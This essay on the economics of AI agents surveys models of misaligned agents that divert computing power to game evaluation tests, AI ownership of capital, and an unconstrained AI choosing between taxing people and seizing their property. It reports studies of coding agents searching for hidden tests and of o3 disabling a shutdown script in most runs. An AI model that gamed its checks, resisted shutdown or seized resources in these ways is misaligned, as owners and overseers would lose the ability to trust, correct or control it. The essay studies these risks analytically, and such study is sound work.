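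Multiplying the probabilities of the ten assumptions treats them as independent, which makes the result too low. If people keep control of AI, their courts, tax offices and property registers probably keep working too, so the assumptions tend to hold or fail together. Kulveit's estimate of one in a hundred is a judgment, and he gives no calculation for it.

One reader who sympathized with him still asked for an example of a model whose conclusions fail. The reader noted that predictions of explosive growth and a shrinking labor share hold even if AI systems are consumers or influence what people want. That seems right for the labor share and mostly right for growth. But it does not extend to the claims about which families get rich or whether a capital tax would work, which take up most of Trammell and Patel's essay.

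Another reader reduced the objections to two: AI might be misaligned, and law, markets or democracy might break down. This reader thought Trammell should say that he assumes neither happens, which would make his analysis useful on its own terms. The essay partly does this. Trammell and Patel say that they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model in a world of capital-driven growth, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. But they don't warn that AI systems might disobey or own property. The subtitle, however, says that Piketty is "probably right about the future", which reads as a forecast.

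Kulveit answered that a disclaimer about misalignment would not be enough, because it leaves open whom the AI is aligned with. Suppose a rich donor sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge because they would be more reliable guardians than people, and lets it reinvest everything it earns. The donor may later regret this and be unable to undo it. The AI systems do exactly what the donor asked, yet no person receives the income or can redirect it. Trammell and Patel themselves expect foundations and trusts that commit to spending slowly to receive a growing share of income.

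## Pinter and Catalini: AI work that owners cannot fully direct or check

Owners can also face the reverse of Kulveit's example, in which they receive everything their AI systems earn, but the systems spend part of their capacity on something nobody asked for. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), asks whether ordinary market prices can keep AI labor on task. So far, the diverted fraction, d, has been an illustrative number, but Pinter derives it from wages, profits and what the AI values.

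### An agent with two goals

In the model, each firm owns a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*, and hands it to an AI agent. (In earlier sections, *A* stood for technology or software quality.) The agent uses *a* units for the firm's work and the remaining *b* units for an unauthorized task. The firm then hires workers to turn the *a* units into output. Its owner knows the agent's objective but cannot enforce how the agent uses the capacity.

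The running example is a software company. Its agent can spend computing power on programs that customers need, or on getting programs to pass evaluation tests without making them work. Passing the tests earns the agent a "proxy score", which the owner would not reward for its own sake. An honest attempt to fix a bug doesn't count as diversion, even if it fails.

The agent chooses b to maximize

J = m × Π(a) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

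- Π(a) is the firm's profit when a units of capacity do useful work.
- m is the fraction of that profit the agent expects to survive a possible disaster that hits all firms at once.
- ψ (psi) is the weight the agent puts on the proxy score. A higher ψ means worse misalignment.
- b₀ sets how quickly the opportunities for gaming run out. Once the agent has diverted b₀ units, another unit adds half as much to the score as the first one did.

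An agent that diverts anything at all stops at the point where

m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work. Y is output, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly output responds to useful AI. The right side is what one more diverted unit adds to the proxy score. If the left side is larger even when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so a misaligned agent may behave perfectly well for as long as this condition holds.

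### How prices restrain diversion, and how shared risk undoes it

If all agents divert more, less useful AI is left for production, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Each remaining unit of useful AI then has more and cheaper labor to work with, which makes it more profitable. Because agents care about profit as well as their score, this gives them a reason to shift back toward useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline.

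When γ is 0.2, a value used in the paper's examples, halving the amount of useful AI lowers output and wages by 13% but raises the value of another useful unit by 74%. If wages could not fall, that value would rise by only 59%, so part of the increase comes from workers earning less.

The opposing force is the risk of a common loss. Pinter assumes that diversion can hurt firms other than the one whose agent diverts, and cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The probability of a loss is

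q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is total diversion in the economy and ξ (xi) measures how dangerous each diverted unit is. A loss leaves people with only a fraction ρ (rho) of their income, so m equals 1 − q(1 − ρ).

The loss cuts profits but not the proxy score. A coding agent, for example, gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the company's revenue tomorrow. When agents expect more diversion elsewhere, m falls, honest work looks less worthwhile, and they divert more themselves. This feedback would disappear if the loss reduced profits and the score by the same proportion, although diversion would still be harmful.

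Price discipline also works only if the agent values the firm's profit and knows its revenue and labor costs. Pinter assumes both. A coding agent whose training rewarded only passed tests might have no reason to react to a fall in wages, in which case the market would not restrain it.

### Two self-confirming outcomes

The feedback can lead the same economy to two very different outcomes. In one example, a common loss destroys 99% of output. The paper gives the diversion levels, and the other rows follow from its formulas.

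| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | 99% | 66% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Expected fraction of profit that survives | 86% | 2% |

Agents have the same goals in both columns. In the right-hand column, each agent expects almost no profit to survive, so gaming the tests is its best option. Since all agents reason this way, the expectation comes true. An unstable outcome lies between the two at 35%, where expecting slightly more diversion leads to even more diversion. The model doesn't describe how an economy would arrive at one outcome or move to the other.

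The weight ψ is 0.023 in this example. An economy with no diversion is possible at any weight up to 0.020. But the high-diversion outcome becomes possible at about 0.017, so agents too weakly misaligned to misbehave in a safe economy could still misbehave in a dangerous one. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome is possible.

### Too much AI, or too little

Real investors spend far less on AI than *GATE*'s planner would, but Pinter finds a reason companies might still invest too much. Each firm takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given when it adds AI capacity. But when all firms add capacity, they bid up wages, which makes useful AI less profitable and so encourages diversion. This makes a common loss more likely, which hurts people directly and encourages still more diversion.

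In the paper's numerical example, each firm installs one unit of capacity, and its agents divert about a third of it. The last bit of capacity subtracts 0.200 from human welfare and adds only 0.141. People would be best off with about 14% less capacity. If owners could prevent diversion entirely, firms would choose the best amount for people, so the excess comes entirely from owners' lack of full control.

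This conclusion can reverse when the economy has two sectors. In one example, people buy a product that combines software with electronic devices. Software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25%. Adding AI to the device sector increases the supply of devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The higher price makes honest work more rewarding for software agents. Each extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units, while each extra unit of software capacity adds about 0.63. Extra device capacity raises welfare and extra software capacity lowers it, so firms had been investing too little in devices.

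A small tax on AI capacity therefore raises welfare if it falls on the software sector and lowers it if it falls on the device sector. Taxing both sectors equally raises welfare slightly. If the tax is 10% of the average cost of adding capacity, the gain is equivalent to a 0.047% rise in consumption.

The two-sector result is more robust to some parameter changes than to others. Expanding device capacity still raised welfare in 25 of 27 combinations of the weights that agents in the two sectors put on their proxy scores. In 11 of those 25, total diversion rose, but the extra useful production was worth more than the extra risk. However, the benchmark assumes that device agents run out of things to game almost immediately, and expansion becomes harmful when they have more opportunities to game. The effect on software agents also reverses if people can easily substitute devices for software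 (an elasticity of substitution above 3.5 in this example).

### Paying for verification

In the basic model, owners cannot influence their agents' goals. Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for agents to get credit for code that doesn't work. Verification lowers ψ, and each further reduction costs more than the last.

More verification reduces diversion but doesn't always make people better off. If all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each firm gains less than it expected when it paid for the checks. Without a risk of a common loss, firms would buy slightly too much verification. With such a risk, they could buy too much or too little.

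Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification reliably helps. In this example, firms spend about 27% of their total AI budget on verification, which cuts ψ by 56%, but their agents still divert 37% of the capacity. Shifting slightly more of the budget to verification leaves useful output unchanged at first, because better control makes up for the smaller amount of AI. Diversion and the risk of a common loss both fall, which then encourages more useful work. This result applies to small shifts from the allocation firms would choose themselves, so it doesn't establish how far the shift should go.

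### One controller for many firms

Firms might also entrust their AI to the same outside provider, which could coordinate all the agents. Pinter models the provider as a controller that values the profits and proxy scores of all its clients and is large enough to affect wages and risk.

A large controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion cheaper. With risk held fixed, putting every firm under one controller has the same effect as raising ψ by two thirds when labor receives 40% of income. But a large controller also takes into account that its diversion endangers all its clients' profits, and this can outweigh the effect on wages. Concentrating control can thus increase or reduce diversion, depending on how dangerous diversion is. The controller's objective here includes only profits and scores, and a controller that also sought to keep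 its position would be a different and more worrying case.

### Estimates from language models

Pinter had no data on how much capacity AI agents divert, so the paper uses guesses collected from language models, three under each of four names: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The guesses were for an imaginary British economy of 10,000 identical software firms, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours over a year. The paper defines a common loss as an event that destroys at least 5% of output.

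| | Range across the 12 central estimates |
|---|---|
| *The language models' answers* | |
| Capacity diverted if there were no common risk | 1% to 6.5% |
| Probability of a common loss if agents diverted 10% of capacity | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Income that people keep after a common loss | 80% to 90% |
| *What the economic model then implies* | |
| Capacity diverted | 1.0% to 6.6% |
| Probability of a common loss within the year | 0.1% to 1.3% |

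All twelve sets of answers imply a single outcome with low diversion. Common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to the diverted fraction, so the feedback barely matters at these values. But the low diversion mostly reflects the estimates the language models supplied, which were 1% to 2% in the responses labeled Claude and GPT and 4% to 6.5% in those labeled Gemini and Grok. The responses also differed in what they counted as diversion. Some described gaming tests inside a firm, and others described interference with shared systems.

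The models also supplied 36 scenarios. The probability of a common loss is 68% in one of them and 83% in another. Pinter found a combination of values, within the ranges given as possible in one response, that has two stable outcomes, one with no diversion and one with 28%. No model had proposed that combination, and nobody has estimated how likely it is. The exercise is most useful for showing which numbers would have to be wrong for the low-diversion result to fail. It is poor evidence about real AI agents, particularly since the respondents were AI systems of the kind in question.

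### Does price discipline survive full automation?

All these examples describe an economy that still needs human workers. Pinter also lets AI take over more human tasks while the amount of AI stays the same, which lowers labor's share of income from 65% to 55%. Output rises by 5% and wages fall by 11%. Diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, because useful AI can do more and so earns more. But at any given level of diversion, wages restrain the agent less than before.

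The paper does not go this far, but price discipline vanishes when production no longer needs people. Price discipline works because useful AI becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. When agents divert half their capacity, the value of another useful unit rises by 74% if γ is 0.2 but only by 7% if γ is 0.9. In an AK economy γ is 1, so the value doesn't change. Then only the shrinking rewards from gaming would limit diversion. If every new machine brings new tests to game, d could stay constant as the economy grows, which would permanently slow an AK economy.

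Risk would also grow with the economy, since q depends on total diversion. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probability of a common loss is 1% when agents divert 10% of capacity. If they divert 2%, the probability is 0.2%. With a hundred times as much AI capacity and the same 2% diverted, the probability would be 18%. At 22% growth a year, capacity would reach that level in about 23 years. The calculation assumes that a diverted unit stays equally dangerous, which might be too pessimistic if each unit becomes a smaller part of a larger economy.

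### How real systems game their grading

Recent tests of AI models show behavior much like the diversion in Pinter and Catalini's model. Developers train coding agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for measured success, usually writing code that passes a set of tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard software problems they had not seen before, in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, dug through the files that store that history, or scanned the whole computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests.

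These attempts clustered on the hardest problems, as the agent's decision rule would suggest, because an agent gives up little by gaming when honest work is unlikely to succeed. But there were no leaked answers to find, so gaming brought no reward. Gui argues that the models had learned a shortcut during training in environments that did leak answers. If so, verification can stop a trick from working without stopping a model from trying it, and the owner still loses the computing power spent on the attempt. In Pinter's model, by contrast, an agent promptly games less once it can no longer gain by it.

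How often models game a task varies widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero down to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all older models by now. The zeros suggest that developers can largely remove the behavior in a given setting, though it may persist in others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) put five models through series of text-based games that contained a way to cheat. Three of the five cheated, including the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. They often played several games before discovering the trick, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. A short test could therefore miss cheating that appears only in longer work.

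These percentages count tasks or attempts, whereas d is a fraction of capacity, so none of them is an estimate of d. An agent may game a tenth of its tasks while using far more or far less than a tenth of its computing power to do it. Epoch AI's models, which reran near-identical experiments to make useless training methods look better, came closer to diversion in the economic sense because they had a fixed budget, but nobody has published the fraction of it that went to the reruns.

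Other tests concern the owner's power to stop the machine. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes experiments by Schlatter and co-authors in which OpenAI's o3 disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs while working through math problems. Telling it to allow the shutdown reduced this to 7 in 100. Some other models of that generation almost never resisted. Schlatter and co-authors attribute the behavior mainly to training that rewards finishing the task, rather than to a survival instinct.

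### When checking becomes the scarce input

In Pinter's model, owners can always pay for more verification. Catalini and colleagues argue that verification will become the economy's main bottleneck, because it depends on human time and experience, while AI labor can grow as fast as computing power.

Their model compares two costs for every task i:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t(i) / S

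Tasks are ordered from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and K combines computing power with the knowledge available to train AI. In the second formula, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's accumulated experience, and t(i) is how long a mistake takes to show, which may be milliseconds for a programming error but can be years for a bad investment. The formula includes the cost of this whole period because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until its quality is known.

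Firms automate a task once that costs less than the human wage. They check the result only if checking costs less than B, the most they are willing to pay for it. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that pass both tests the "Safe Industrial Zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check form the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms may deploy AI anyway.

Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that a job costs $100 to do and $20 to check. If AI cuts the cost of doing it to $1, the total falls from $120 to $21, nearly all of it for checking. Free AI would save only another dollar, but a firm that skips the check can do the job for $1. Competition therefore pushes firms hardest to skip checking when AI is cheapest.

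This squeeze will not affect some work, because it is easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples, since people can confirm an answer without knowing how the AI found it. Their argument applies better to business strategy, long-term investments and large bodies of code.

### Why human checking may get worse

In the model, people learn to check work by doing it. Experience settles at the level

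S = (time spent on routine work + time spent on simulated practice) / rate of forgetting

If AI takes over 80% of the routine work and nobody practices in other ways, experience eventually falls by 80% and checking becomes five times as expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". As possible early evidence, they cite Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That study measured employment, so it doesn't show that young workers' judgment has suffered.

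Experts also train their replacements, because each correction they make to an AI system produces data that helps automate the same correction later. An individual expert gains little by refusing, since a competitor will accept the fee. The paper calls this the "Codifier's Curse".

Firms could use AI to check AI, as developers already do to monitor their own agents. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the system it checks may overlook the same mistakes, so more work would count as verified while less of it was right. The concern is reasonable, but they assume the size of the problem in their model. The problem should be much smaller for a checker that works differently, such as a program that tests each step of a proof.

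### The hollow economy

Work that nobody checks can pass every automated test, meet its targets and bring in revenue while failing at what people wanted. An AI tutor might keep students happy by giving them the answers. A trading system might earn steady profits by taking on a small risk of ruin. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting loss as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of AI labor, s is the fraction of its work that people can verify, and τ (tau) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the AI's aims match human intent. (They write X with a subscript. It is unrelated to Pinter's X.) The loss is zero if people can check everything or if the AI wants exactly what they want.

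For example, with 100 units of AI labor, 60% of it verified and τ at 0.9, the loss is 4 units. Suppose AI labor then grows tenfold while the verified fraction falls to 30% and τ to 0.7. Verified work grows fivefold, from 60 to 300 units, but the loss grows more than fiftyfold, from 4 to 210. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the problem could look minor at first.

The loss uses up resources that people could have consumed or invested:

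new capital = output − human consumption − X − wear

If it grows quickly enough, the capital stock shrinks while measured activity booms. Catalini and colleagues warn of this "Hollow Economy". They expect the hidden failures to come to light suddenly, and cite a small precedent, the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, a house-buying business whose pricing algorithm had systematically overvalued homes.

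Their equations don't quite produce this story. Only verified AI labor counts in their production function, so unverified work cannot raise output, whereas in the story it makes measured output soar. This also means that a perfectly aligned AI system adds nothing to output unless somebody can check it, which seems too strong, because people benefit from a great deal of work they never inspect. They leave a full formal treatment of over-deployment and several other extensions to a later version, and they do not estimate the model from data. They make a good case that unverified work could distort growth figures, but they give little idea of how large the distortion would be.

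### What scarce checking does to growth and wages

The paper's production function implies that a permanent need for human oversight would rule out AK growth, even if AI could do everything else, though the paper doesn't dwell on this. The function combines ordinary capital, verified AI labor and human oversight (steering and checking), with an elasticity of substitution of one. If each has an exponent of one third (an illustrative value), then doubling ordinary capital and AI labor, but not human oversight, raises output by only 59%. Growth from accumulation alone therefore slows down, as it did before AI could do human work.

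The need for human oversight would also keep the labor share from falling to zero. With the same values, and if competition pays each input its marginal product, the people who steer and check AI receive a third of output however much AI there is. Restrepo's economy has no such requirement, and its labor share vanishes. Catalini and colleagues draw this contrast themselves, arguing against Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* that people will be missed. But if AI learned to do the checking as well, Restrepo's result would hold again.

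Wages can be very unequal even when labor's share of income is stable. In this economy, doing work that is hard to measure protects a worker's pay, but education alone does not. Once success at a task can be measured, AI can learn the task and the wage falls toward the cost of computing power, even for highly trained people. Experts who can judge uncertain results and firms that can afford to insure them earn more. Some demand may also remain for work that people value because a person did it. But anyone can lose their advantage when measurement improves, and if routine jobs no longer train new experts, the income from checking goes to fewer and fewer people.

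High pay for experts can make the bottleneck worse. If wages rise faster than experience does, a better expert checks the work in less time but at a higher total cost. Firms then reserve experts for work where failure would cost them a lot, such as medicine or defense, and leave other work unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms always buy too little verification when they don't bear the full cost of failure. They would use strict liability and compulsory insurance to make firms pay for the damage their AI does, which would make firms willing to spend more on checks. They also recommend simulated training for future experts and better tools for seeing what AI systems are doing. Pinter's wage effect suggests that firms don't necessarily buy too little verification, but both models support spending less on additional AI and more on checking the AI that firms already have.

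### AI that gains nothing lasting

In both models, AI can waste resources but cannot accumulate wealth. Pinter assigns all wages and dividends to people, so the AI-held share, ζ, is zero throughout. Only the agent values its proxy score, which it cannot save, invest or use to obtain more computing power. Catalini and colleagues let AI consume real resources, and they consider a "successor" view under which that consumption counts toward social welfare. But their AI owns no capital either, so the resources it consumes this year do not give it a larger claim next year. Studying AI that keeps and invests its income requires a different model, such as the one by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka.

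Neither paper models a seizure of power. A common loss in Pinter's economy destroys part of one period's output, and the same owners then carry on with the same rights. In a version where people build up AI capacity over time, a 20% loss even lowers the probability of another loss for a while, from 4.9% to 3.0%, because less AI remains and useful work becomes more valuable. This may fairly describe a large cyberattack or a failure of shared software, but not a loss after which people could no longer decide what to rebuild.

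## Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka: an economy in which AI owns capital

AI that keeps its earnings can buy more computing power, use it to earn more, and then buy still more. To model this, economists have to stop treating machines purely as objects. Korinek did so in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), eight years before Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka published their model.

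### Machines that use resources for themselves

In standard models, people consume, work and follow their preferences, while machines absorb investment and do what their technology allows. Korinek thinks one description fits both. People need food and machines need electricity, both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. The same equation then applies to either:

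L in the next period = G(x) × L

L is the number of people or machines, x is what each of them absorbs, and G rises with x. G equals one when each absorbs just enough to keep the population steady. This description applies to machines whether or not they are conscious.

In the simplest version, people and machines do the same work and share a fixed resource T, such as land:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

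A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one person and one machine do, and α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the land. As in Thomas Malthus's theory of population, the population grows until everyone lives at subsistence level, so better technology increases the number of people without making them richer.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. Landowners receive a third of output. A person and a machine each need one unit of output to keep going, but the machine does three times as much work.

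| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| People own all the land | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| People and machines own half each | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

In the second row, machines earn only their upkeep. Korinek notes that the equations would look the same whether people owned these machines or the machines were "emancipated but broke". Output is highest in the bottom row, where no people are left. Korinek uses this kind of case to reject the idea that an economy needs human customers. In this example, people need about 30% of the land to maintain the population they had without machines.

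Korinek finds that as machines keep improving, human wages and the human population fall to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- machines have no property rights, so people keep all the income from land
- machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human consumption
- machines need something that only people can make

The first exception looks too narrow in the example above. People who kept half the land would gain from better machines, because their rent would rise with output. The pessimistic result seems to require that machines keep acquiring land. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) lists ways they could do so legally, by saving more patiently or earning more than people, or illegally, by outwitting people or using force. One proposed remedy is a "human reservation", a set of resources that people own but cannot freely sell.

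*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, reports Korinek's view that technology companies are early examples of such agents, absorbing growing amounts of resources to improve themselves while their shareholders have little say. Korinek estimated that this part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human part almost stagnated. The comparison is a stretch because people still own those companies and use their products. But it usefully shows that if chips get cheaper faster than food and housing do, growth looks faster when economists measure it in the things machines use.

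Korinek also wrote about this future with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarizes their paper, competition from fast-multiplying AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people and leave them too weak to defend their property.

### Physical capital as the bottleneck

Growiec and colleagues separate AI software from the machines it runs on. Output comes from physical capital K and cognitive work S, and either people (H) or AI can do the cognitive work:

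Y = [αK^θ + (1−α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1−β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

K includes chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary equipment. Machines and instructions are useless without each other, so θ is negative and the elasticity of substitution between K and S is below one. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. If ω is negative, AI is a tool that needs people to operate it. If ω is between 0 and 1, AI can do all the cognitive work alone.

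They go through five scenarios, in order of how much people lose their role.

| | Human work | Where income goes in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Essential | To capital and human work |
| Partial automation | Essential for some tasks | To capital and human work, after a larger temporary rise in AI income |
| Full automation | Not essential | To physical capital |
| Dual human and AI economy | Continues in a shrinking human sector | To physical capital, which AI increasingly owns |
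| AI economy | Irrelevant | Wherever AI sends it |

AI services earn almost nothing in the long run, even under full automation, because firms can copy software onto every available chip. The scarce inputs are therefore chips and robots. For example, if capital earns a third of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and cognitive work is one half, a tenfold increase in cognitive work relative to capital raises capital's share to 83%.

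For capital's share to approach 100%, cognitive work must outgrow capital indefinitely. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which would leave the share constant at some lower level. The direction of their result is plausible, but the limit of 100% doesn't follow from both assumptions together.

Human income is

Inc = (1−τ_K)(1−ζ_K)rK + (1−τ_H)wH + (1−τ_AI)(1−ζ_AI)p_AI·AI + T

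where r is what a unit of capital earns, w is the wage, p_AI is the price of AI services, each τ (tau) is a tax rate, and T is now a payment that the government makes to everybody. In most growth models both ζ terms are zero. In the dual economy they rise toward one.

### How capital passes to AI

AI systems would first gain control of the income from AI services. Companies might let them manage it because competitors that did so made more money, or the systems might take it by force. They might have legal personhood, act through human "puppets" or break the law. They could then use the income to buy physical capital, and ζ_K would start to rise too.

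The next table uses invented growth rates for illustration. AI starts with 1% of all capital. Its holdings grow 25% a year and human holdings grow 5% a year, both compounded continuously.

| Year | AI-held share of capital | Growth of all capital | Human capital compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.2% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7% | 6.4% | 1.6 |
| 23 | 50% | 15% | 3.2 |
| 34 | 90% | 23% | 5.5 |

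World growth accelerates, but people keep getting richer only at the old pace, so they might hardly notice a change for the first ten years.

The 5% figure is the weak point of the argument. If physical capital earns nearly all income, people who own chips and robots could rent them to AI systems at the market rate and grow rich along with them. Human holdings would fall behind only if people saved less than AI systems, invested worse or could not do business with them. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving and market structure unspecified, so they expect the human share to vanish but don't derive that result.

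They also expect that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. If AI won, it could take all the capital and set human income at any level, possibly zero. Growiec and Prettner study the risk of extinction in separate work.

### Foreign owners and autonomous AI

The ζ terms can stand for capital that foreigners own. Growiec and colleagues point out that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether profits go abroad or to autonomous AI. In both cases, the country's output includes what the machines produce, but residents don't get the profits. Gross national income already leaves out profits paid to foreign owners, but nobody publishes a similar figure for AI.

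The comparison with foreign ownership works for one country but not for the world. When profits leave one country, people in another spend them, so foreign ownership cancels out globally, while AI ownership does not. Foreign owners also have governments that can sign tax treaties, and they usually need courts to protect their claims.

Inequality among people can fall when income leaves the human economy. In the earlier example of a small economy with 5,800 units of capital and 100 people who each earn a wage of 0.67, suppose that ten people own all the human-held capital. If none of the capital income goes to AI (ζ = 0), each owner has an income of 194, about 290 times a worker's. If 95% of it does (ζ = 95%), each owner has 10.3, or 15.5 times a worker's. Workers earn the same in both cases, so inequality falls only because the owners lose most of their income, which Growiec and colleagues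 drily call a "first-order inconvenience".

Even this equalizing effect depends on people having other income, such as wages. If everybody lived on capital alone and lost 95% of it, the ratio between rich and poor incomes would stay the same. A government that tracked only inequality could credit its policies for a decline caused by humans losing ownership of capital.

### Taxes and transfers when AI is an owner

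Growiec and colleagues survey redistribution policies assuming that people avoid an AI takeover, and they limit their main recommendations to "human-aligned" AI. Under that condition, the policies that keep reducing inequality are universal basic capital and a capital tax that funds a basic income, provided the income rises with the capital stock. Both target physical capital. A tax on AI services, such as a charge per token (the units of text that language models process), helps at first but later raises little because income from those services dwindles. Tradable permits to build chips and robots work like a capital tax but are harder to evade, since companies pay before they build.

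AI ownership weakens universal basic capital, because the policy can share out only what people still hold. In the example with 100 people, equal shares would give each person 19 a year in capital income if ζ were zero, but only 0.97 if ζ were 95%. Growiec and colleagues want these shares to be non-transferable so that inequality doesn't return. The same rule would stop people from selling their shares to AI buyers, much like Korinek's reservation.

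Consumption taxes do worse in the small economy, where a 20% tax on human consumption raises 320 when people own everything and 26 when AI holds 95% of the capital. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect this problem once autonomous AI produces most value and uses a growing share of resources. They propose taxing the AI systems themselves, and treat setting the rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch each year. A high tax now leaves less AI capital to grow and be taxed later, so the best rate depends on how patient people are. In the simplest version, where each doubling of consumption is equally valuable to people (log utility), the best tax takes 2% of the AI's capital each year if people discount the future by 2% a year, and 5% if they discount it by 5%.

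Unlike fish, which can't refuse to be caught, AI that owned most of the economy might refuse to pay this tax. A government that could collect it every year would still have a great deal of control over the AI.

### Saving when ownership is insecure

Growth models in which households save assume that people expect to keep what they save. Under log utility, Korinek and Suh's formula for consumption growth reduces to the return on capital (after wear) minus impatience, so a return of 25% and impatience of 2% give growth of 23% a year. If 5% of human-held capital passes to AI each year, the return that people actually receive is 20%, and they choose consumption growth of 18%. (These numbers, like the others on saving here, are illustrative.)

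Log savers don't save less in this case, because they consume 2% of their wealth each year whatever the return. The whole slowdown therefore comes from the capital they lose. If AI reinvests that capital, total growth stays between 23% and 25%, and AI holds over two thirds of all capital after twenty years.

A small chance of losing everything affects saving differently. Suppose people have a 5% chance each year of a takeover after which nothing they saved could help them. They then discount the future by 7% and consume 7% of their wealth a year instead of 2%. Until a takeover happens, their consumption still grows 18% a year, but now growth is slower because they save less, and this slows the whole economy even if no takeover ever happens. In the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one reader argued that the prospect of everyone dying soon should have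 little effect on saving unless it is quite likely. This is roughly consistent with the formula, in which a 1% yearly risk lowers growth from 23% to 22%.

People may also not know who owns what. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) lists the usual problems with unclear ownership. Owners can't easily sell the property or borrow against it, they neglect its upkeep, and some of it lies idle. A data center whose AI operator disputed the shareholders' title would probably have all these problems, and ζ would be hard even to define.

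### Would AI respect human property?

The dual economy lasts only as long as AI leaves human property alone. Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that once AI outcompetes people, humans will have a stake in the future only if existing laws, contracts and property rights survive, so AI systems need a reason to preserve these institutions.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi explains why he thinks AI would protect even idle human owners. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because seizing Alaska would destroy trust in property everywhere, and he points to the collapse of production in Russia after the Bolsheviks nationalized industry in 1918. AI systems that robbed people would likewise have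 to worry about which of them would be robbed next.

Assadi accepts that this fails if AI systems settle on a different rule about whose property counts. A single system that outgrew all others would have nobody to fear. Systems that coordinated perfectly wouldn't need property rights to prevent conflict with each other. AI systems might also agree that only AI can own property. Assadi's main historical warning is 19th-century Tasmania, where settlers destroyed a technologically isolated society that had no authorities to negotiate with. He expects AI to enter the economy gradually, in mixed organizations of people and machines, which would make a clean split between humans and AI less likely.

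The gradual path is the part most open to doubt. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 5–10%, well below Forethought's estimate of roughly 50%. AI progress seems to have sped up since then.

Powerful AI might face a control problem of its own. Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI system that must invest in power before it can take people's resources. Gans, an economist, argues that the system might hold back because it couldn't be sure of controlling the other AI systems to which it delegated the job.

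Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, drops that restraint and asks what an AI system would do if it cared nothing for people and no government could punish it. If people can flee to a rival AI system, it takes only part of what they make, so that they stay. If they can't flee, it may still prefer to tax them every year rather than take everything once, because people with nothing left produce less. It chooses the tax if

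v ≥ (S − R) / (S − s)

S is what the AI gains by seizing everything this year, s is what it can still take in each later year, R is the yearly tax revenue, and v is the value it places today on one unit received next year. If S is 100, R is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes rather than seizes if v is at least 0.67. Thompson expects v to be high because AI doesn't age, and warns that building AI to care only about the short term could backfire by making seizure more attractive.

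Even an AI system that lives forever can be impatient in this sense if the economy grows explosively. If it can earn 25% a year on what it seizes, it should value next year's unit at no more than 1/1.25, or 0.8. It would still choose to tax in the example above. But if people produced little that it wants, so that R is 2 and s is 0, while their land and machines were still worth 100, it would tax only if v were at least 0.98, so it would seize everything instead. Explosive growth therefore raises both the value of the capital people own and the AI system's incentive to seize it.

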